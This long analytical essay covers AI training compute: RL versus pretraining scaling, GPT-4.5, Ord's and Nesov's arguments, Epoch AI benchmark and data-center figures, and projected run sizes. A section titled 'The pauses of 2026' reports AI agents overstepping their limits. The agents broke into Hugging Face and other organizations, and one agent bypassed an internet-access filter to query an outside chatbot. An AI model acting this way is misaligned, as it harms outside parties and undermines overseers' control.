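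DeepSeek's models show how little compute this took at first. The RL for R1-Zero, its experimental reasoning model, took 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of the chip-hours used for pretraining. The finished product, DeepSeek-R1, used the same pretrained model as DeepSeek-V3 and came out less than a month later. It scored 139.7 on the ECI, compared with 133.1 for V3. Non-reasoning models took about a year to improve by that much.

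Epoch AI estimates that reasoning techniques let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. For example, a model that would otherwise take $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training would need only $20 million of pretraining with these techniques and the same $2 million of post-training. Epoch AI says that the tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies by benchmark.

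OpenAI could in principle have applied the same RL to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. RL at a new scale takes many trial runs, and each is slower on a larger model. It also requires suitable problems, which people first have to build. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. A smaller model with as much RL as OpenAI could manage was the quickest way to release something better.

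Apart from Tootoonchian's remark, most of this is reconstruction by outsiders. It is plausible, and all of these obstacles are temporary, because new data centers open, hardware for serving large models improves, and the easy gains from RL run out. A less comfortable possibility is that OpenAI built a much larger model, found it hardly more useful than a small one, and concluded that building larger models was not worthwhile.

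### What GPT-4.5 showed about scaling

GPT-4.5 disappointed many people. You believes that OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a smaller model, and that this was a disaster from the company's point of view.

It did better on benchmarks than its reputation suggests. It scored 137.6 on the ECI, higher than any earlier non-reasoning model. That was 11 points above the original GPT-4 and three above that Claude model, though its confidence interval overlaps with the Claude model's. But OpenAI's own o1, which had a lower price and was probably built on a base model similar to GPT-4o, had reached 142.7 two months earlier.

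Models also began to lose the lead faster. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, as The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports, and no later model has led for much more than three months. Since February 2024 the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median time in first place has been about seven weeks. When rivals release improvements this often, even a training run ten times larger looks like a small advance over the latest model.

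*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* checks whether GPT-4.5 scored as well as expected for its pretraining compute. It first estimates how much benchmark scores rise with compute, using eight text-only Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released all eight within eight months in 2024, so the differences between their scores should come mainly from compute and hardly at all from better algorithms. The essay then uses this trend to predict the scores of a model trained with ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 matched or beat that prediction.

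This is decent evidence that scaling had not broken down, but the test was an easy one to pass. OpenAI also had almost two more years of research to draw on. At the threefold yearly rate that Crox found, better algorithms alone would have added another factor of eight or nine in effective compute. A model with both more compute and better algorithms should have beaten a compute-only trend by a wide margin, though it is hard to say how wide, because part of the measured algorithmic progress comes from post-training methods that GPT-4.5 did not get.

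### Ord and Nesov on the value of a tenfold increase

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who wrote a series of essays on AI scaling in 2025, thinks that people who argue over whether pretraining has stalled often mean different things. They may mean the scaling law (the relationship between compute and prediction loss), how quickly developers increase pretraining compute, or the practical value of each tenfold increase in compute.

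Ord accepted that the scaling law may well hold without a kink. But he thought that the growth of pretraining compute for frontier models had slowed from more than tenfold a year to less than threefold, and that each tenfold increase now brought less practical benefit, possibly because developers had already trained on all the books and had only things like Reddit comments left to add. He noted that almost three years after GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model had only about twice GPT-4's compute by Epoch AI's estimates, that OpenAI had quickly withdrawn GPT-4.5, and that xAI, which had scaled the most, had only about the fifth-best model. Overall, he judged that pretraining was contributing about half as much to AI progress as it had before GPT-4, at least for the time being.

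Ord is right about how training compute has grown for the leading models. For the record runs, however, growth slowed to about fivefold a year in 2020, well before GPT-4, and has stayed near that pace since.

The value of a tenfold increase in compute is harder to determine. Vladimir Nesov, a commentator on AI hardware and training, replies that hardly anyone has observed the effect of one. Users compared GPT-4.5 with the models of 2024, some of which had already used several times GPT-4's compute, so they saw the effect of only a three- to fivefold increase. (By the estimates in the table, GPT-4.5 used about five times as much compute as GPT-4o.) Nesov argues that developers could in principle increase compute about 2,000-fold over GPT-4 between 2022 and 2028, and that people can't judge the effect of an increase that large from one small step. Nor had anyone yet seen a version of GPT-4.5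 with reasoning training.

The step was small by Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, under which three to five times the compute lowers the loss by 5% to 8%, while 2,000 times lowers it by 32%. A 2,000-fold increase amounts to between five and seven such steps. Almost everyone regarded GPT-4 as a large advance over GPT-3, and that was a 70-fold increase, or about three steps. If each step still improved models as much as it did then, a 2,000-fold increase would bring nearly two more advances of that size.

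Ord doubts that each step up in compute still improves models as much as before. Nesov's argument doesn't resolve that doubt, because a step too small to reveal a fall in returns can't rule one out either.

Nesov later named Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both from November 2025, as the first models to combine much larger pretraining with up-to-date RL. He guessed that their pretraining had used 8 to 15 times GPT-4's compute. Their results were mixed. Gemini 3 Pro set an ECI record of 153.1, almost three points above the previous best, but Opus 4.5 scored 150.0, the same as GPT-5 three months earlier, which probably had a smaller base model.

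Ord and Nesov also draw opposite conclusions from the cost of serving large models. Ord counts models being too expensive to serve as part of what it means for pretraining to stall. Nesov attributes the expense to a hardware limit that newer machines are already lifting.

### Where the progress came from

Since September 2024 the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, according to Epoch AI. The faster trend began while the leading models' training compute was barely growing.

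Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the speed-up was real. The study fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of the data, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and checked how well each predicted the later part. The four measures were the ECI, WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning tasks), an index of maths benchmarks, and the logarithm of the time horizon that the evaluation organisation METR tracks. The time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time.

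On every measure except WeirdML, two separate straight lines fitted the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line starts higher and climbs two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so the data can't establish a precise growth rate. WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suspects that RL training hasn't focused on such work. The study could also have missed a change, because it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

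The measures that sped up mostly test mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer and RL works best. Faster progress there is weaker evidence about progress in law, management or choosing research questions.

The timing suggests that reasoning models may not be the only cause of the speed-up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the ECI almost doubled from April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. In METR's data, progress sped up by 40% from October 2024, a date that fits reasoning models better.

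RL training can raise a model's score both by improving its answers at a given length and by teaching it to make good use of a much longer chain of thought. Ord found that the longer chains accounted for most of the improvement when developers first turned ordinary models into reasoning models. In one comparison, the chains were about 30 times longer. The RL had added only around 1% to the cost of training, but the company now has to pay for about 30 times as much compute every time someone asks a question.

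### Ord's estimate of what RL compute buys

In October 2025 Ord tried to work out how much further RL could improve models. He started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One plots o1's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, against the compute used for RL, and the other plots it against the compute used for inference. Both show compute on a logarithmic scale.

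A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, a slope half as steep. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take a 10,000-fold increase. OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, roughly fit this pattern, with its score rising from 26% to 88% after about 10,000 times more RL. Ord concluded that using ten times the RL compute improves performance about as much as using three times the inference compute.

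To compare RL with pretraining, he used earlier estimates, one of them from Epoch AI, that a 100-fold increase in training compute is worth about as much as a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. Since RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, matching one GPT generation would take a million times more RL compute.

Ord attributes RL's inefficiency to how little the model learns from each attempt. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token it predicts, but in RL it may generate thousands of tokens and then learn only whether its answer was right. He estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

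Even so, scaling up RL took little extra compute for the improvement it brought, because RL started from almost nothing. If RL compute is a fraction r of pretraining compute, making it ten times larger multiplies total training compute by (1 + 10r)/(1 + r).

| RL compute before the increase, relative to pretraining | Total training compute after ten times more RL |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times as much |
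| 10% | 1.8 times as much |
| 100% | 5.5 times as much |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times as much |

A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 suggested that its RL compute had already matched its pretraining compute. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind. He estimated that RL compute had grown about a million-fold by late 2025, while total training compute had at most doubled. Another million-fold increase in RL compute would multiply the total by almost a million.

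The growth of RL compute therefore had to slow. Epoch AI cites an estimate that it was growing tenfold every four months, or a thousandfold a year, and judged in September 2025 that this couldn't last much more than another year. After that, RL compute can grow only about as fast as total training compute. If total training compute grows fivefold a year, RL compute will gain 0.7 orders of magnitude a year instead of three. If each order of magnitude improves models by the same amount, RL's yearly contribution will fall by about three quarters.

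Epoch AI made a different forecast from similar arithmetic. It agreed with Ord that the period when RL needed relatively little compute was ending, but it expected this to make pretraining attractive again and lead developers back to larger total runs. It thought that OpenAI's next flagship would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. Ord instead expected compute to contribute less to progress from then on.

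The million-fold figure is uncertain. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of its charts, so Ord had to infer the scale, and his RL slope comes mainly from one competition's questions. He then multiplied several rough exchange rates together, and small errors on a logarithmic scale become large errors in the result. If ten times the RL compute were worth five times the inference compute instead of about three, the million would shrink to about 20,000. A 20,000-fold increase would still be expensive and far off, but it would be possible, unlike a million-fold increase.

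Another reply to Ord was that RL is valuable because it makes longer chains of thought useful, so the next thousandfold increase in RL could enable as much as the last one did, and people will pay far more for a model that can finish longer jobs. Ord agreed about the longer chains but doubted that most people would pay so much more. Many consumers pay about $1 a day for AI, and he could imagine $10, or at a stretch $30 if AI came to cost as much as owning a car. They couldn't afford a thousandfold increase in the cost of each answer until chips and algorithms get much cheaper. He thought such an increase was more plausible for some businesses, and gave coding as an example.

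The index's growth has not slowed so far. Between October 2025, when Ord made his calculation, and June 2026, the best ECI score rose from 150.3 to 162.5, a rate of about 18 points a year. This is evidence against an immediate slowdown, but it doesn't refute the calculation, because developers were training on larger clusters by 2026 and the index doesn't account for how much each answer costs.

### Experiments on RL scaling

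Ord had to work from company charts because developers publish little about RL. Researchers have since run controlled experiments, but on a far smaller scale.

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours testing different ways of doing RL, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

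Here R₀ is the success rate before RL and C is the RL compute. A is the ceiling the model approaches with unlimited RL, C_mid is the compute that achieves half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In the largest experiment, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run closely predicted the model's later results, up to 100,000 chip-hours.

That result helps the optimists, because developers can justify an expensive run more easily when a cheap one predicts its outcome. The ceiling helps Ord, since it means that RL on a given model and set of problems eventually stops producing gains. But the ceiling can be raised. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision lifted it from 0.52 to 0.61, and a larger model had a higher ceiling. Many other popular refinements changed only how quickly the model reached its ceiling. A ceiling measured on 53,000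 maths problems is also weak evidence about what happens when a developer keeps adding new and harder tasks. Even allowing for faster chips, the largest run in the study used around a thousandth of the chip time that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

For forecasts it matters more how RL and pretraining work together. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, which let them train many small models from scratch and check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of chess reasoning, and then used RL on puzzles, with a reward only if every move in the solution was correct. They fitted the results of 36 combinations of pretraining and RL with this formula:

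R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles that the model solves on its first attempt, L is its loss after pretraining, N is its number of parameters, and T is the number of pretraining tokens. C_RL is the RL compute, and C_ref is a fixed reference level. Before the S-curve flattens, each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same amount, g, to the success rate, which is the kind of diminishing return that Ord described.

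But g is larger for models with more pretraining, so more pretraining both gives RL a better starting point and makes each tenfold increase in RL improve the model more. This supports Nesov's expectation that a larger base model would make a better reasoning model. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model they trained on mathematical text.

They also calculated that the best share of compute for RL rises with the total budget, from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), a theoretical study, also finds that pretraining should get the largest share, but in its model the best RL share rises at first and then falls as the budget grows. If either result carries over to the largest models, a split like Grok 4's, with about as much RL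 as pretraining, gives too much compute to RL. That is far from certain, because the chess experiments used at most about 1e20 FLOP of RL, millions of times less than Grok 4's total compute.

The chess results also suggest that RL can teach a model something that pretraining didn't, but not reliably. RL clearly improved the models' first attempts, but for all except the smallest models it barely changed how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct. More pretraining often did improve that. On easy puzzles, RL mostly reinforced good moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes found correct moves that the model had given almost no probability, and sometimes made a wrong move more likely.

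### The second premise after 2025

Most of the rapid progress of 2023 to 2025 doesn't support the second premise, because the models behind it used little more training compute than GPT-4. They improved through better algorithms, a kind of training that took little compute because it was new, and more compute for each answer. A forecaster who attributes the ECI's rise of 14 points a year to a fivefold yearly increase in training compute is crediting that compute with gains that came largely from other sources.

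The evidence from these years doesn't refute the premise either. GPT-4.5 is the closest we have to a clean test of ten times more pretraining, and it did about as well as a compute-only trend predicts, without the RL that would have made it competitive. The chess results are a reason to expect more from combining that much pretraining with RL. I would put more weight on them for mathematics and programming, where the evidence is, than for work whose quality a program can't check.

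More now depends on the premise that larger training runs produce better models. In 2024 and 2025, developers could improve their models quickly while the best ones stayed within a few times GPT-4's compute. RL now accounts for a substantial part of training compute, so another tenfold increase in either pretraining or RL requires a much larger run. If that run yields little improvement, there is no alternative in sight that would cost as little as the earlier gains did.

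## 2025 and 2026: Gigawatt data centers and larger runs

In late 2024 the largest clusters had about 100,000 H100s. A full step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would have needed a run of 2e27 FLOP, which would have taken one of these clusters about 19 months. By November 2026 the largest site had almost 15 times the capacity of such a cluster. Satellites can photograph a data center, but outsiders can't see how many of its chips work on one run, so the evidence for larger sites is much better than for larger runs.

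### The new sites

Epoch AI tracks the largest sites through satellite images, permits and company filings. It measures them by IT power, the electricity the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling, and by H100-equivalents, which compare chips by their peak speed at 8-bit precision. Where the number and type of chips are known, it multiplies the count by the server power per chip. Otherwise it often infers the power from the visible cooling equipment, which is less reliable. Epoch AI says in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* that about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

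The table gives Epoch AI's figures for late November 2026, along with the next stage it projects for each site.

| Site | Users | H100-equivalents | IT power | Next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1.48 million | 1,246 MW | 1.82 million in February 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 1.02 million | 824 MW | None |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 0.82 million | 1,037 MW | 1.75 million in March 2028 |
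| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | 0 | 0 | 3.7 to 4.1 million in January 2028 |

Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) built its data center, Colossus 2, fastest. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that land clearing began around February 2025 and that the first 110,000 or so Nvidia GB200 chips were running by October. Another 110,000 chips had been added by April 2026, and at least 220,000 more by June. These counts come from SpaceX's stock-market filing and roughly match the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. In January 2026 Musk claimed that the site had reached 1 gigawatt, but 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that a satellite image showed cooling for only 350 megawatts. Epoch AI now estimates that the site's IT power was 239 megawatts at the time.

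OpenAI's site at Abilene has eight buildings, each with about 103 megawatts of IT power and 127,000 H100-equivalents. Oracle owns the chips. The first building took 16 months from land clearing to full operation in September 2025, and the second followed in December. Building 4 was due by March 2026 according to a regulatory filing, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that it opened with building 3 in May. Oracle said in September that it had delivered six buildings, and gave no date for the other two, which make up a quarter of the site's listed capacity. Epoch AI assumes that they opened on 1 November, because building 8 looked in March much as building 3 had looked seven months before it opened. OpenAI had also planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that the company moved the planned extra capacity elsewhere and that Microsoft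 took the 900-megawatt site next door.

New Carlisle is the largest part of Project Rainier, the group of data centers that Amazon built for Anthropic. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* that the project spanned three states and that Claude was running on 1 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. About half of those chips were in Indiana, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. The New Carlisle site grew from seven buildings in June 2025 to 18 in October 2026. It has more power than Abilene but less computing capacity, because Trainium2 does less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's newer chips.

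Meta's Hyperion has no chips running yet. Meta plans to open the first phase in early 2028, three years after clearing the land. Epoch AI's projection for Hyperion has fallen from 5 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 to 4.1 million in *Meta Hyperion* (September 2026) and 3.7 million on its dashboard in November. Even 3.7 million would be two and a half times the capacity of Colossus 2, for about 30% more IT power, so Epoch AI is assuming a more efficient generation of chips. Meta says that Hyperion will eventually reach 5 gigawatts, but Epoch AI has found no concrete evidence that the Louisiana site alone will reach that.

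Sites that have opened had modest delays. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that New Carlisle would reach a gigawatt in January 2026 and Colossus 2 in February. New Carlisle was about two months late and Colossus 2 up to four if that gigawatt included cooling and other overhead, but both were more than half a year late if it meant IT power alone. Plans for sites that don't exist yet are less reliable. On 30 October 2026, Epoch AI cut its projection for a site at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.3 million, according to its *AI data centers updates*. Until then, Epoch AI had expected the site to become the world's largest in late 2027.

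The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. The long-run trend in training compute is faster, at fivefold a year. To sustain that trend while sites grow more slowly, developers have to train for longer, use a larger share of each site, switch to a lower-precision number format or join several sites together, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5.

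### From a site to a run

The hardware formula converts a site into the largest run it could support. Rounded up, Colossus 2 has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, each with a BF16 speed of about 0.99e15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilization for 90 days, this gives:

1.5 million × 0.99e15 × 0.40 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 4.6e27 FLOP

That is about 220 times GPT-4's training compute. In 39 days, Colossus 2 could complete the 2e27 FLOP run mentioned at the start of this section. In FP8, it could do about 9.2e27 FLOP in the same 90 days.

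Halving the FP8 speed to get the BF16 speed works for the Nvidia chips at Colossus 2, but it won't work for every future site. Nvidia's next-generation Rubin chips are about 4.4 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16, so a site full of them would have less than half the BF16 capacity you would expect from its number of H100-equivalents. Hyperion may well use Rubin chips.

### Why no run gets a whole site

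The 4.6e27 FLOP is a ceiling, and several things keep actual runs far below it.

Data centers receive their chips in stages. From October 2025 until the following spring, Colossus 2 had about 278,000 H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of its November 2026 capacity. Together they could have done about 8.6e26 FLOP in 90 days in BF16. Training takes months, so a model released in the spring of 2026 depended on the hardware of late 2025, and models trained at the sites of late 2026 can't be finished until 2027.

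Many large sites also have several tenants. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and with Cursor, a coding-assistant company that SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to buy. Measured AI's newsletter article *xAI's Colossus Cluster* lists the start-up Reflection AI as a fourth user and reports that Cursor used the site for reinforcement learning on its own model, Composer. If SpaceXAI kept half of Colossus 2 for one run, the ceiling would drop to 2.3e27 FLOP.

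Its older site, Colossus 1, shows that some capacity is poorly suited to training. SpaceX leased all of the site's more than 220,000 chips to Anthropic, which uses them for inference. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, the site's mix of chip types made it inefficient for training Grok. In a large training run the chips work in step, so the fast ones wait for the slow ones. Inference suffers much less from this, because separate groups of chips can answer separate requests.

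Each company then has to divide its compute between customers and research, and within research between final runs and everything else. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, and the roughly $5 billion it spent on research compute that year would have paid for about ten runs like Grok 4's. Researchers use experimental compute to test training methods on smaller models, generate data, and train models that the company never releases. The split may have changed a great deal by 2026, when both companies had far more paying customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes newer estimates of how much compute each leading developer uses for research and for inference. The estimates count the chips a developer uses, whoever owns them, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute.

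Nesov estimates that a leading AI company had 1 to 2 gigawatts for its own use at the end of 2025, and that one pretraining run took about 300 megawatts, or 15% to 30% of the total. The 300-megawatt figure is his judgement of what a company could spare, since no developer has disclosed such a split.

This judgement is plausible because the same run had come to need a much smaller share of OpenAI's compute. At the start of 2025, a run of 1e27 FLOP would have taken at least 200,000 of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 chips, the commitment that Josh You called irresponsible. By the end of that year, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so the same 200,000 chips would have been about 12% of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* derives the 1.7 million estimate from the power capacity OpenAI disclosed. Anthropic had significantly less compute than OpenAI then, so a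 run of this size would have taken a larger share of it.

### How large the runs of 2026 were

The effect of the new sites should show in Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced as a preview in April 2026, and in an OpenAI model from the same period code-named Spud. Neither company has published its model's training compute. As of September 2026, the largest known run on Epoch AI's list was still Grok 4's, at about 5e26 FLOP.

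Outside estimates of Mythos's training compute range from 5e26 to 1.3e27 FLOP. Nesov's estimate, the highest and most explicit, starts from 300 megawatts, enough to power about 200,000 H100s or 300,000 Trainium2 chips. Either set of chips can do about 4e20 FLOP per second in FP8, which gives 1.3e27 FLOP over three months at 40% utilization. Another outside analyst first guessed about 1e27 FLOP based on Anthropic's overall chip supply, then lowered the guess to about 5e26 after further thought.

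Anthropic had enough hardware for Nesov's figure. New Carlisle alone had about 500,000 Trainium2 chips in October 2025, so his run would have taken 60% of them, or 30% of all the chips in Project Rainier. His estimate is therefore possible, but this doesn't show that such a run took place. Anthropic also charges $10 per million input tokens for Mythos 5, a later version, which is twice the price of Claude Opus 4.6. The higher price is consistent with a larger model, but prices depend on what customers will pay as well as on what the model costs to run.

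The estimate depends heavily on the number format. Nesov assumes FP8 because Nvidia has favoured it so heavily in Rubin and DeepSeek has shown that FP8 training works. If Anthropic used BF16 on the same chips for the same time, the run would come to 6.5e26 FLOP, only 30% more than Grok 4. His estimate also covers only pretraining. If Anthropic used as much compute again for RL, as xAI apparently did for Grok 4, the total would be 2.6e27 FLOP. The table shows the growth each version would imply over the 37 months from GPT-4 to Mythos.

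| Version of the estimate | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 | Growth per year since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-based guess, as lowered | 5e26 | 24 | 2.8x |
| Nesov's run, but in BF16 | 6.5e26 | 31 | 3.0x |
| Supply-based guess, as first made | 1e27 | 48 | 3.5x |
| Nesov's run in FP8 | 1.3e27 | 62 | 3.8x |
| The same, with as much RL as pretraining | 2.6e27 | 124 | 4.8x |

Nesov's central figure implies just under fourfold growth a year, a little below Epoch AI's range of four to six for the trend. Steady fivefold growth from GPT-4 would have reached 3e27 FLOP by April 2026. So the record for the largest run has probably kept growing, but only the most generous version of the estimate puts it back near the old trend. Half of the multiple in the table's bottom row comes from the switch to FP8, and the top row shows no growth beyond Grok 4.

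The change is clearer among the leading models. Most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Even by the lowest of these estimates, Mythos used at least 24 times as much. Anthropic's Opus 4 took about 1.5e26 FLOP in May 2025 by Epoch AI's speculative estimate, so the company would have increased its training compute by a factor of three to nine in 11 months with Mythos. xAI had already trained at this scale with Grok 3 and Grok 4. In 2026 Anthropic, whose models were among the best in the world, apparently decided that a run of this size was worth its cost, whereas OpenAI seemed to have decided against one with GPT-5.

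### Whether ability jumped

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has barely risen above its earlier trend, which suggests that a return to larger runs has not sharply accelerated progress. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best score was growing by about 15 points a year. At that rate, it would rise from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to 166 in early September 2026. In *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), Epoch AI scored OpenAI's new flagship at 167.

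A difference of one point is well within the uncertainty of these scores. The two highest-scoring models in November were apparently Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, but comparing them with September's 167 needs care because Epoch AI switched the index to a Bayesian statistical model on 4 November. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* explains that the new method handles uncertainty better. The switch alone can move scores, so a fair comparison needs GPT-6 Astra's score recalculated by the new method. The day after the switch, Epoch AI's dashboard showed growth of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so there was still no visible break in the trend.

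Anthropic's own models do show something like a jump. The company charted a version of the index, with a different set of benchmarks, in the system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) for Mythos Preview. Measured from that chart, Opus 4 scores about 140.5, Opus 4.6 scores 152.6 and Mythos Preview scores 161. The 12-point gain from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 took almost nine months, while the gain of more than eight points from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview took two. At 14 points a year, a gain of eight points would normally take about seven months.

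This is the best evidence so far that a larger run helped, but it is weaker than it looks because two months is only the gap between release dates. Anthropic may have worked on Mythos for a year or more alongside the models it was releasing. A company that releases small updates while it prepares a big model will show a jump when the big model arrives, even if its underlying progress is smooth. As a rough comparison, GPT-4.5 had about ten times GPT-4's compute and almost two more years of research, and scored 11 points higher. An eight-point gain from a run several times larger than Opus 4's, with better post-training as well, is consistent with that.

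The steady trend in the best score is also compatible with different accounts of what compute contributed. Ord and Epoch AI both expected the gains that RL could deliver with little compute to run out around this time. If they did, larger pretraining runs may have kept the index on trend. But if those gains continued, RL and better algorithms could have produced much the same scores while the extra pretraining added little. The index isn't enough to determine which account is right, and forecasters would draw opposite conclusions from them about the next tenfold increase in compute.

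To separate the causes, an outsider would need pairs of models that differ in only one respect. Meta's Llama 3.1 models came close to this for compute, because Meta trained them at three sizes (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters) in the same period with similar methods. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 came close for RL, because DeepSeek built R1 on V3's pretrained model. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos, Anthropic may have changed the model's size, its data, its RL and the amount of text it writes before it answers, and Anthropic has not published how much each contributed. OpenAI's models present the same problem.

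RL works best where a program can check the answer, so a larger pretraining run should help more on work that needs judgement or that nobody can quickly mark as right or wrong. Broad gains on such work would be indirect evidence that pretraining had contributed. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. A high score on the index therefore doesn't guarantee reliable work. Epoch AI would have to give the same tasks to models from before and after the increase in compute to show what the increase had changed.

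### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their training because their models had broken into other organizations, not because they lacked chips, money or power. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of hacking ability. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says OpenAI then paused RL training aimed at deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests, paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

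OpenAI halted a training run again in September, after an agent in the run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The company said it would also pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). Later that month OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

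Pauses this short have little effect on the growth of training compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, a two-week delay makes the run that a company can do by a given date about 6% smaller, while a six-month delay makes it less than half the size. During a pause, a company can still use its chips for customers or for less risky training. The known pauses mostly affected RL and work with tools, in which a model takes actions and can reach other computers. Pretraining on text involves neither, so a company could in principle continue it while RL is on hold, though finishing the model would still have to wait for RL.

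The five premises of the argument for short timelines don't include this limit. How strict it is depends on how models behave and how well a company can contain them, and more spending on data centers won't necessarily ease it. More capable agents are harder to contain, so the pauses could become longer as the runs grow. The pauses have been brief so far. By 17 November, seven weeks after the news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Epoch AI had published its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra.

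## 2027 to 2031: How large the next runs could be

By outside estimates, the largest run behind the models of early 2026 took between 5e26 and 2.6e27 FLOP. Large data centers take about two years to build, so forecasters can make rough projections of training runs for the next few years. In both 2025 and 2026, Nesov projected that training compute could keep growing three- to fourfold a year until about 2028, after which growth would slow sharply. In 2025 he attributed the slowdown to limited funding, and in 2026 to the limited total supply of AI computing power.

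### The 2025 projection

Nesov's 2025 essay, *Slowdown After 2028*, compares the hardware available for the leading training runs of three years.

| Year | Training system | Peak speed in BF16 (FLOP per second) | Cost to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s (GPT-4) | 7.2e18 | |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 1e20 | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips (Abilene) | 1.1e21 | $22–28 billion |

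Peak speed rises about 160-fold in four years. The fourth root of 160 is 3.55, so that is 3.55-fold growth a year.

Some of this growth comes from higher spending. The cost of a system rises about 5.5 times from 2024 to 2026, or 2.35 times a year. The rest comes from better price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar buys. Including networking and buildings, 1e15 FLOP per second cost about $45,000 with H100s and costs about $22,000 with Blackwell chips. Price-performance therefore improved 1.42 times a year, close to the long-run trend of 1.39 that Nesov takes from Epoch AI. Multiplying the two rates gives 3.3, slightly below 3.55 because the cost figures cover only the second half of the period, when growth was slower.

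Nesov then extends the cost trend of 2.35 times a year, which puts the price of a leading system at about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He calls the 2028 figure borderline plausible (whether investors would pay it is a separate question) and thinks the 2030 figure can't happen unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. The company-wide spending that Epoch AI tracks is rising faster than his trend, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, but it covers serving customers and running experiments as well as training.

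A $140 billion system would run at about 1.5e22 FLOP per second and could do a run of 5e28 FLOP in three and a half months. Its speed would be about 2,000 times that of GPT-4's system. If spending stops rising at that point, compute grows only as fast as price-performance, at 1.4 times a year. The time needed for another 2,000-fold increase is then:

ln 2,000 / ln 1.4 ≈ 22.6 years

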